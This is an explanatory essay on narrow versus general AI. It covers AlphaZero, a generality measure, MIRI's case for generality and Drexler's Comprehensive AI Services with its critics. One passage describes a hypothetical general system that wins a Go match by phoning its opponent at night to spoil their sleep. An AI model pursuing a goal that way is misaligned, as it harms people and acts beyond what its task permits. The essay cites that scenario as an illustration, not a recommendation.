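# Narrow and general AI: whether specialised systems can match general ones, and what generality adds

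## What narrow and general mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chess engine, can perform only one task or a small family of tasks. A general system can perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. Some researchers think that many narrow systems together can be as useful as one general system, while others think that breadth brings gains no collection of narrow systems can equal. The answer matters to companies deciding what to build, and to anyone who hopes to have the benefits of AI without its most general forms, which some researchers consider the most dangerous.

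### Three points on a scale

Generality is a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997, is near the narrow end of the scale. It evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's project history, *Deep Blue*, and judged them by rules that engineers and chess masters had written and tuned. None of this carried over to other tasks. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, points out that Deep Blue could not play even draughts, a simpler board game.

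AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016, also played only one game, but it acquired its skill differently. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), says that AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself while training reinforced the strategies that won. Very little of this method is specific to Go. DeepMind later removed the human games and the shortcuts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, and named the result AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes applying the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Starting from only the rules, with 5,000 specialised chips generating practice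 games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training.

So the method was fairly general, at least across board games, but the trained systems were not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Foundation models are much more general. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by a Stanford University research centre, and means models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. One such model can draft letters, translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry, so developers don't have to train a separate copy for each task.

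These abilities come from training. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network's output misses its target, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to bring the next attempt closer. Pre-training, the first and largest stage for a foundation model, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images.

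### Four properties behind one word

When people argue over whether a system is general, they may be thinking of the range of tasks it can do, the range of tasks it can learn, the range of subjects it knows about, or whether it acts as an agent.

What a system can do and what it can learn to do need separate names, because they can differ. AlphaZero's algorithm could learn three games, but each trained copy could play only one. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that even humans are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they sort published definitions of artificial general intelligence partly by whether they concern what a system can do out of the box or what it can learn to do. They prefer definitions based on learning, because a tester can measure how fast a system picks up a new skill but could never finish listing everything it should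 already be able to do. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed organising AI as a set of services, also builds on the distinction between learning and competence. Other definitions combine the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting of scientists, covers any system that already handles many kinds of task or that developers could adapt to do so. It excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

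Foundation models make the distinction even less clear because they do some of their learning while in use. Someone can type in the rules of a card game invented that morning, and the model will play it without further training.

Knowledge is also distinct from generality. If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with two people who move to a new town. One memorises the route to each shop, and the other studies the map. The memoriser may well be quicker on familiar trips, but only the map-reader can find an address that neither has visited. A model that has absorbed many textbooks may resemble either of them. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, could recite far more than a human child but reasoned less generally. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, and the piece concedes that no mature theory of generality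 exists to check the guess against. A right answer looks the same whether a system recalled it or worked it out, so only tasks unlike anything in the training data can separate the two.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Generality and agency are often discussed together, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score generality and autonomy on separate scales from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and only 2 for generality, because it acts with little supervision but does nothing except drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, while AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that a system can have more of one property than the other.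 Agency is also easy to add. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 but a higher autonomy score once developers connect it to a browser and other tools. An argument that general AI is dangerous may therefore really be about agents, and it needs checking for that.

### Narrow systems and adapted models

Many products sold as specialised AI are built on general models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a customer service chatbot that one company designs and another company's general system powers. Such a chatbot might answer only questions about parcels, but that limit comes from its instructions and filters, and the underlying model could also write a sonnet or correct code. This is an adapted model, meaning a general model tuned or equipped for one field, so it is specialised in use but not narrow in what it can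 do. A forecasting model trained only on weather records is narrow, because no change of instructions would enable it to do other tasks such as writing or coding.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for governing the most advanced models, says a regulator could distinguish foundation models from narrow ones by the breadth of their training data and the range of their uses. Weather data are too narrow to meet the first criterion, and a model that only generates music has too few uses to meet the second. Many cases are less clear. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's guidelines make the classification depend on "significant generality" without defining the phrase, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal news site Technology's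 Legal Edge.

Experts also classify the same system differently. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls its scientific models "highly specialized". His description fits the definition of a narrow system given above better, because the tasks, though many to a biochemist, all belong to one small group of related problems.

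How to interpret much of the evidence depends on whether a system is narrow or adapted. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a foundation model on medical scans, and the adapted model reads them better than the original. This shows that adaptation helps, but not that a system with no general training could have done as well. Adaptation also has a drawback, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* identified early. Adapted models inherit the defects of the model they come from, so a hundred specialised products built on one foundation model may share a single fault.

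### A way to measure generality

An average score can't show whether a system is general, because a system that is fairly good at every task can get the same average as one that is excellent at half of them and very bad at the rest. In 2021, a team of AI and cognition researchers proposed a way to measure generality separately from overall ability, which they call capability. They arrange tasks by difficulty and define a fully general system as one that solves every kind of task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. A specialist solves some very hard tasks but fails some trivial ones.

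In the invented example below, two systems attempt the same tasks, half numerical and half verbal, with equal numbers in each difficulty band. System A solves the easier tasks of both kinds but not the hard ones. System B solves every numerical task and no verbal ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at difficulty 0 to 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Solved at difficulty 1 to 2 | 90% | 50% |
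| Solved at difficulty 2 to 3 | 10% | 50% |
| Solved at difficulty 3 to 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability (C) | 2 | 2 |
| Average difficulty of solved tasks (D) | 1.05 | 2 |
| Spread | 0.45 | 2 |
| Generality, rescaled | 0.95 | 0 |

Capability is the area under the curve that plots success against difficulty. Each band here is one unit wide, so the area is the sum of the four success rates, which is 2 for both systems. Spread is the square root of C × (2D − C), where C is capability and D is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. If a system solves everything up to difficulty C and nothing harder, D is exactly half of C and the spread is zero. Missing easy tasks and solving harder ones instead raises D, which increases the spread. Generality is 1 divided by the spread. To compare results between tests, the team rescales generality to run from −1 to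 1, where 0 means that success is unrelated to difficulty.

The team applied the measure to people, animals and machines. One test was to fill in the missing letters in a series. Two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions scored well on capability but were less general than most of the human participants. They solved some difficult series that fitted this pattern but missed easy ones that followed another.

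The measure describes how evenly a system performs within a chosen set of tasks, on a chosen scale of difficulty. This limits its use in the dispute, because someone still has to choose a wide enough set. On a standard exercise in sorting iris flowers into three species, 419 classifying programs averaged 0.75 for rescaled generality. The humans on the letter series averaged 0.45, but that does not make a flower sorter more general than a person.

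### Three claims in one question

The claim that a general system is worth more than a collection of narrow ones could mean any of these:

- A general system does each task better than a narrow system built for that task.
- A general system does the whole set of tasks more cheaply.
- A general system does things that no set of narrow systems can do.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A general model might do worse than a specialised system at every task that has one, and still be the cheaper way to cover the thousands of small jobs that would never justify the expense of their own systems. Hassabis argues that breakthroughs in energy and medicine require general systems that can find connections between subjects, but he also expects those systems to call on specialised tools where those do better, such as AlphaFold for the structure of a protein.

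The claims also need different evidence. Head-to-head tests on single tasks can show which system does a task better, provided that the specialist is narrow and not an adapted general model. Comparing costs means adding up the cost of training and using the whole set of systems. It is much harder to test whether general systems can do things that no collection of narrow ones can, because the result depends heavily on what joins the collection together. The collection is still narrow if people or a simple program pass work from one system to the next. But if joining the systems requires a component that can follow the work in every field, the collection already contains a general system, and the test no longer compares narrow systems with a general one.

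As of December 2026, the strongest public general models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI agents, working alone or in large teams, have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

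## The case that general ability is worth more than a collection of narrow skills

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that general ability is worth much more than a list of separate skills. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book, they agree that intelligence consists of many skills but say that these overlap substantially. Their argument is based on where the overlap comes from and what a system can do with it.

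### Tasks that share hidden parts

Someone who learns to drive a blue car can drive a red one without further practice, because both need the same steering, braking and judgement of traffic. *General intelligence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, uses this example to show how one ability can cover tasks that nobody trained for. Engineers who wanted a system that drove only blue cars would have to add something to stop it from driving red ones.

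Most pairs of tasks look less alike than this, but the article claims that many of them share underlying subproblems. Captaining a ship, forging metal and fighting with a spear all require people to correct their movements as they go and to build long plans out of short, practised sequences, though an ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have seen little in common between them. A brain that became better at these two subproblems would improve at all three trades. The article calls this example hugely oversimplified. Its main evidence that shared subproblems exist is that humans outdo chimpanzees at a great many tasks that evolution prepared neither species for.

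Tic-tac-toe is the opposite extreme, since a system clearly doesn't need to be able to do everything a human can do in order to play it. The article concedes that even superhuman Go needed no general AI, contrary to some serious predictions. For some tasks, general ability is worth nothing. Suppose someone picks a long random string of characters and publishes only its hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. A trivial program that stores the string can produce it immediately, but even the most general system imaginable could not, unless it inspected the program or tricked it into revealing the string.

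Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* calls two fields separate if a system can learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. People who give general intelligence a large role expect fewer fields to be separate. They would predict that a system good at designing cars is close to being able to design aircraft. They might also predict that the first AI to become superhuman at designing cars, including their software, would be at least as good as humans at finding new mathematical proofs. Others think that humans apply general intelligence to everything because it is the only tool they have, and that the most efficient artificial engineer might be far from able to prove a theorem.

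The strongest general models of 2026 both write software and prove theorems, as the first view would predict. But their developers trained them on both code and mathematics, so this doesn't show that one ability led to the other. The prediction is also hard to test because there is no formal theory of generality, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede. Without a way to measure in advance how similar two fields are, a supporter can explain any failed prediction by saying that the fields were less similar than they looked.

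*General intelligence* gives a reason to expect more overlap between trades than people can see. Learning about the brain revealed work that different trades have in common, so learning more should reveal more, and people should adjust their beliefs now instead of waiting. But the history of AI also includes surprises in the other direction. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014) pointed out that programs had won at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! without general intelligence, and that cars could navigate busy roads but do little else. He thought this record should have made researchers less confident about general intelligence than they were in 1956. Foundation models have since weakened that point, but the earlier surprises still show that discoveries don't always reveal more overlap.

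A general system could also turn out to be a bundle of narrow ones. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* asks whether every general method for solving real-world problems is an ensemble of many narrow methods. If so, engineers might match a general system by assembling the right narrow methods. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested a middle position, in which the general part of a mind is mostly machinery for acquiring specialised skills.

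### Plans that cross several fields

AlphaGo could influence a game only by choosing legal moves. *General intelligence* describes a hypothetical general system whose goal is to win a game on a real Go board. The system might learn that its opponent is a person, that people play worse after a bad night, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then phone its opponent in the middle of the night before the match.

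This plan works only if the planner understands every link, so knowing about phones isn't enough without knowing about sleep. Because plans can combine fields, the number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of fields. A system that understands ten fields can look for plans in each one and in 1,013 combinations of two or more. Most of these combinations would be useless, but the planner needs only one plan that works.

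Ordinary goals can require general ability. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), completing a complex task over a long period, when events keep disrupting plans, requires fairly general skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. A company building a hospital, for example, may have to deal with a bankrupt supplier, a flooded site and a hostile planning committee, and nobody can list all the obstacles beforehand.

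MIRI also requires persistence in pursuing the goal, which is a matter of agency rather than breadth. Stockfish, the chess program, keeps adapting to its opponent's moves but can only play chess, while a chatbot may be able to answer all kinds of questions about phones and sleep without ever making a call. The midnight call needs both agency and breadth, so some of generality's apparent advantage in the example comes from agency.

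It is unclear how many valuable goals require such breadth. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of much of human biology, and curing ageing more likely still, but they say they are unsure.

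MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) considers a system that learns only medical facts that a weaker AI has extracted from research papers. MIRI describes the facts of medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world", and expects that a system could not keep improving at medicine forever without starting to reason about that world. But it also says that such a system might produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before reaching that point. Even people who think generality matters enormously can therefore imagine a fairly narrow system doing some of the most valuable work in science, although MIRI expects that it would still need reasonably general abilities to predict and plan.

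### Maps and routes

*If Anyone Builds It* describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises routes, while Beth studies the map. Beth takes longer to plan each trip, but her knowledge has more uses. She can find a way around rush-hour traffic, and what she has learned would even help her design another town's streets.

The map is worth the effort for someone who makes many different trips. A town with 20 destinations has 380 one-way trips between them, and memorising them all would take a long time. Alice needs only a few, so memorising those works fine for her.

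Vafa and colleagues (2024) ran something close to this test on neural networks in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its origin, its destination and its turns so far. The networks never saw a map. The most accurate one made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street plan the team reconstructed from its routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan. The networks' route planning also broke down when the team forced detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had no coherent map, which would make them more like Alice.

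Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate network and found that it did have a map. From its internal activity they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network had also learned the streets, they activated its representation of one intersection, supplied a legal move and checked which other representation grew most. For 77% of the streets, that representation was of the correct next intersection. The network also had a kind of compass that pointed towards the destination. When the researchers disabled it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

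Even with this map, the network made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides much longer than those in its training, and on 25.6% when the researchers forced detours. The network's representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so it can confuse one intersection with another when its signal for the taxi's current position weakens. Strengthening the signal prevented many of the errors.

These results partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, because practice at predicting turns was enough to produce a map. But the map did not make the network reliable on unfamiliar trips. The network was also narrow, since it could only drive around Manhattan. A narrow system can evidently have a good map of its own field, so the advantage of maps over routes isn't necessarily an advantage of general systems over narrow ones.

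### What a general learner gives up

Beth's flexibility makes her planning slower, and a general system may have a similar drawback. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method can outperform random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem gives equal weight to problems without any pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

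The reply compares two ways to predict a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A specialist rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for this coin. A general rule, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no opinion about the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first flip, the general rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. If 146 of the first 200 flips are heads, it gives 147/202, or about 0.728, which is close to the specialist rule's 0.73. For a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, 200 flips might include 14 heads. The general rule would then give 15/202, or about 0.074, while the specialist rule would still give 0.73.

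The general rule therefore does almost as well as the specialist here, as long as early mistakes do little harm. If the predictor's survival depends on the first few flips, the specialist rule is the better choice. A coin also has only one number to learn, whereas a general learner in a field such as medicine might need more data than anyone has. On average, the general rule never beats the specialist on the specialist's own coin, so the example shows only how a general system could nearly match specialists across many tasks.

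Predictors can be more or less general. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about 1/2 for heads, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every later flip.

### A model in which the specialist wins

Armstrong's essay includes a toy model of when general ability is worth building. A system has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Armstrong chose multiplication to reflect a point from another forum member, Wei Dai, which implied that a mind with one very weak ability would lose to a more general one.

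Under the product rule, a specialist can be more powerful than a generalist that takes the same effort to build, even though the rule seems to favour generalists. Armstrong supposes that three systems take equal effort to build. The generalist has abilities of (10, 10, 10), so its power is 1,000. A system with (20, 20, 5) has a power of 2,000, and a specialist with (100, 5, 5) has the most, at 2,500.

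The specialist wins because of the assumption about effort. Its abilities add up to 110 points, and the generalist's to only 30. If every point took the same effort, the effort that builds the generalist would produce a specialist with only (20, 5, 5), whose power is 500. A specialist with 5 in each of its other two abilities needs more than 40 in its strong one to beat the generalist.

Armstrong suggests two possible reasons why specialised ability might be so much easier to develop. Raising the spatial ability of a social intelligence might upset a delicate balance, and systems might improve themselves more easily in a narrow field. Armstrong still remained convinced that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most concern.

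The result also depends on how the abilities combine. If a system is only as powerful as its weakest ability, the generalist wins with a score of 10, against 5 for each of the other two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) orders such rules by how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Of the rules below, the ordinary average is the most forgiving and the weakest-ability rule is the strictest. The product and the harmonic mean (the number of abilities divided by the sum of their reciprocals) are in between.

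| Rule | (10, 10, 10) | (20, 20, 5) | (100, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 15 | 36.7 |
| Product | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Harmonic mean | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Weakest ability | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Fourati applied rules of this kind to published scores for GPT-5 (2025) on ten abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision. Its average was 58%. Its geometric mean, which ranks systems in the same order as the product, was 16%, and its harmonic mean was 0%. These two figures were low mainly because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

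A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16% is fragile because it depends on that number. One 10,000 times larger could still be small, but it would raise the 16% to about 40%. People also clearly found GPT-5 useful for many jobs despite its poor memory, so a strict rule can't describe all work.

### Which tasks follow which rule

An average best describes the value of separate jobs, such as translating a contract and reading an X-ray. Their values add up, and a bad translation doesn't make the X-ray reading worse. Someone with a list of such jobs can choose the best system for each, which favours specialists.

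Sales are closer to a case where the factors multiply. A shop's revenue is the number of people it reaches, times the share who buy, times the average amount a buyer spends. If advertising reaches ten times as many people but the share who buy halves, revenue still rises fivefold, provided each buyer spends as much as before.

The weakest-ability rule applies to tasks in which every part must succeed. A new drug has to work, be safe enough to take and be possible to manufacture, and excellent chemistry can't make up for a fatal side effect. The midnight phone call is similar, because one missing part ruins the plan. If a plan has three independent steps that succeed 99%, 99% and 10% of the time, the whole plan works 9.8% of the time. Perfecting the two strong steps would raise this only to 10%.

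A lone specialist does badly at these tasks, but a collection of specialists could have a strong system for every step. In Armstrong's model, if three specialists that each score 100 in a different ability combined perfectly, they would make a system with (100, 100, 100). That would beat the original generalist under every rule in the table, though at three times the effort. Armstrong assumes, however, that specialists combine badly. Joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), whose power of 2,205 is less than that of either specialist alone.

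One reader objected that computer scientists already have an optimal method for combining the predictions of several experts. Armstrong replied that the hard part is combining systems from different areas, such as a social chatbot and a stock market predictor. Another participant gave the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time when planning an expedition between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. An expert on ships can say how long a proper inspection takes, but not whether that time would be better spent at court.

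## The case that many specialised services can do the work of a general system

Organisations deal with Columbus's problem by giving someone the job of dividing up time. A chemical company employs chemists, mechanical engineers and accountants, and also managers who may know little about any of these trades but can decide how much time and money each group gets. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects AI to develop in a similar way. He describes AI services, such as translation or image recognition, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded time and resources. Some services coordinate others. Together they could eventually cover every task, so he calls the model Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 talk of the same title, he said that "comprehensive" in this name plays the role that "general" plays in "artificial general intelligence".

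### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler thinks standard definitions of superintelligence confuse these two abilities. Even in humans they can be separated, because an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate them by freezing a system after training and releasing copies that do the task without learning anything more.

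Learning can also happen away from the systems that do the work. Human drivers learn mostly from their own trips, but a company with 1,000 self-driving cars can pool the data from all of them, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. The cars together gather as much experience in a day as a single car would in almost three years. The training cost per car is a thousandth of the total.

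If learning and competence are separate, a method that can learn anything doesn't have to produce a general system. AlphaZero's algorithm produced a separate player for each board game, and a company could similarly use one very general method to produce thousands of narrow systems.

The separation is less clear in systems that learn during use. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, objected that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while running. Foundation models already do some of this, as with the newly invented card game, so even a model whose weights are fixed may be able to do tasks nobody trained it for.

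### A service that develops other services

No fixed list of services can cover a task that nobody foresaw, so Drexler treats the development of new services as another service. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that a program can build another program without changing itself. Learning organic chemistry changes a person's brain, but a service that trains a chemistry system can stay unchanged.

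He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service covers part of this space, like a tile on a floor. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, it goes to a slower and more expensive service that trains a new system for that kind of task. If that fails, the request goes to AI research services, which look for new network designs or training methods. The first request of a new kind may take a long time, but later ones can use the resulting service.

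To match requests with services, software could represent both as vectors, or lists of numbers, and look for the closest match. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose a request has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A service at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while a service at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector. The online retailer Alibaba was already using a fast search of this general kind to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. Drexler thinks the picture of tiles would still be useful if another matching method worked better.

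This scheme makes the collection of services general without making any one service general, provided that the development service isn't general either. Drexler argues that it needn't be, because AI development also divides into fairly narrow technical jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Other services would interpret what clients want, test new systems and monitor them in use. Interpreting requests looks like the hardest of these jobs to keep narrow, since clients can ask for anything.

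### One request from start to finish

Drexler outlines a chain of services for engineering design in general. If an engineer needed a lighter bracket to hold an antenna on a spacecraft, the request might go through these steps:

1. A conversational service discusses the bracket with the engineer, using sketches and earlier designs, and produces an informal description.
2. A second service turns the description into technical requirements, such as the maximum mass, the forces at launch and the range of temperatures. It checks with the engineer if these conflict.
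3. A design service proposes shapes, a simulator tests them, and a third service scores the results against the requirements. They repeat this until some designs are good enough.
4. A shared library stores useful designs for later jobs.
5. Further services screen the best designs and compare them with competing ones. The engineer then chooses, perhaps accepting a slightly heavier bracket that costs much less.
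6. After launch, data on the bracket's performance go back to the services that develop design tools.

If no simulator could handle a new alloy, the development service might train a new one on laboratory measurements and add it to the collection. No service in the chain has the goal of getting a spacecraft built, and each stops when it delivers its result. Drexler expects real chains to divide the work further, because designing a circuit requires different methods from designing an aircraft wing or synthesising a molecule.

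The engineer can inspect the work between steps, but this takes time. Peter McCluskey, another commentator whom Hanson quotes, considered a plan for curing cancer that services had divided into smaller goals for humans to check. He thought the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with using a single agent.

In reply to people who find a single agent simpler than many specialised services, Drexler argues that the agent would have to do all the same steps internally, because "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away."

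### What a single agent would add

According to Drexler, people who expect AI development to end in a single self-improving agent usually argue either that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably become such an agent, or that the agent would be so valuable that somebody would build it.

Drexler counters the first reason by arguing that AI improves through research and development, in which some systems build better versions of others and none has to rewrite itself. He made a similar argument in nanotechnology, his earlier field. The AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler favoured manufacturing with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves.

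Drexler answers the second reason by arguing that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, and the development service can supply new ones on demand. He concludes that an agent able to do everything would offer no compelling extra value.

This conclusion depends heavily on the word "comprehensive". Drexler uses it to mean "general", so by definition an agent couldn't provide anything that a comprehensive set of services lacked. He says that anyone who disagrees has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as infeasible. The definition doesn't settle whether engineers could build such a set, or whether it would be as fast, cheap and reliable as a single system.

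The argument is also mostly about agency. Drexler accepts agents that provide a bounded service, such as self-driving cars, but objects to combining breadth with open-ended goals and self-modification. He thinks people will probably build such an agent unless somebody prevents it. The argument does not rule out that a broad system without open-ended goals or self-modification could still be very useful.

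### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to know some chemistry, and a good translator of novels has to understand people's motives. Drexler therefore expects the best translation systems to know about almost everything. Their task would still be bounded, because they would only turn one string of characters into another. Developers who optimised such a system for quality and efficiency would remove any computation that didn't help it translate. Drexler uses the example mainly to show that broad knowledge can be safe, but it also bears on how useful specialised systems can be.

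Such a translator would perform a narrow task but have much of a general system's knowledge. Services for legal advice, teaching and medical diagnosis might need much of the same knowledge. If so, developers who trained each one from scratch would repeat much of the training.

In 2016, Google researchers trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, using no more adjustable connections than a network for a single pair. It performed reasonably close to the best single-pair networks. Drexler cites this result as evidence that a system can represent meaning independently of any one language. The result also suggests that developers might avoid a lot of repeated work by building the part that tasks share only once.

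### Training one system on everything

Older translation programs analysed a sentence's grammar before translating it. Developers replaced them with networks that learn the whole task from examples, an approach called end-to-end training. In the comments Hanson quotes, Shah took this as a general lesson of modern AI, saying end-to-end systems had also won in computer vision and were beginning to win in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

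Drexler accepts end-to-end training for individual services but doubts that it makes sense for all tasks at once. In his 2018 talk, he imagined training one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what it would be rewarded for. He saw no reason to treat these tasks as one.

Drexler also thinks that separate components can learn skills that are more widely useful. He says a system trained only on roads will rarely see children chasing balls, but a component that models people could learn about this from playgrounds. Both the driving system and a system that converses with passengers could then use that component.

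Shah replied that the balance changes as developers get more data, larger networks and more computing power. Structured systems might do the hardest tasks at any given time, but end-to-end systems would later take over those tasks while people found even harder ones for structured systems. He conceded that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

Foundation models partly resolve Drexler's question about rewards. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and this single task gives it practice in both organic chemistry and ancient Greek. Drexler was wrong to think that no single task could cover such different subjects. But developers usually then train models for more specific purposes, and predicting text doesn't by itself teach a robot to play tennis.

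A single network can also divide labour among its parts. Drexler describes a translation system in which one part sends pieces of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them roles. This supports his view that specialisation is useful, but shows that a system can develop its own specialists without engineers building separate services.

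### Tasks and abilities that resist division

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo says he can't see how one service could understand Drexler's ideas while another wrote the critique of them. As he wrote, he relied on an overall impression of those ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much of what he already knew, and kept changing. He accepts that a general system may have separate parts, but he doubts that humans understand thinking well enough to choose the best parts, and expects systems that learn their own internal structure to do better.

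Drexler answers that services can exchange vectors they learned during training instead of communicating in ways that humans designed, and that developers can jointly fine-tune services that often work together. This would let an essay-writing service use much richer information than a written summary. However, the more closely two services depend on each other's internal signals, the more they resemble parts of one system.

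Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, combining the services in one system would probably be more efficient, and more so if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because developers wouldn't have to keep retraining it. Drexler would instead put a shared ability in a separate component that many services can use, such as a model of human concerns. This avoids some duplication, but if most services rely mainly on the same few components, those components do much of what a general system would do.

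Another difficulty is combining services for an unfamiliar task, which Ngo thinks would require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world. In the spacecraft example, moving the antenna might make the bracket unnecessary, but noticing this takes some knowledge of radio, structures and the mission's purpose. If the engineer doesn't notice, the overseer must, and an overseer that could do this for any request would be a general system.

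Ngo guesses that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services. The two would then disagree about how well the divided overseer could compete with a unified one. Developers now build many products on the same foundation model, which supports Ngo's view of shared abilities but leaves open how far they can divide the overseer's work.

### What firms make and what they buy

Hanson takes the critics to mean that tasks are lumpy, so that one service might have to do a broad set of tasks because dividing them would be much less efficient. (He had argued separately that innovation is rarely lumpy.) He compares the critics' view with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalist firms would merge until a few giants ran the economy. Most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become that large.

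Economists study the limits of firms by asking what a firm makes itself and what it buys. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. An airline might plan its own flight schedule but buy its meals from a caterer. Where neither reason applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson compares this to software, where he thinks people overestimate how easily programmers can build large systems without much structure. He expects AI systems of very broad scope to need more internal structure than today's.

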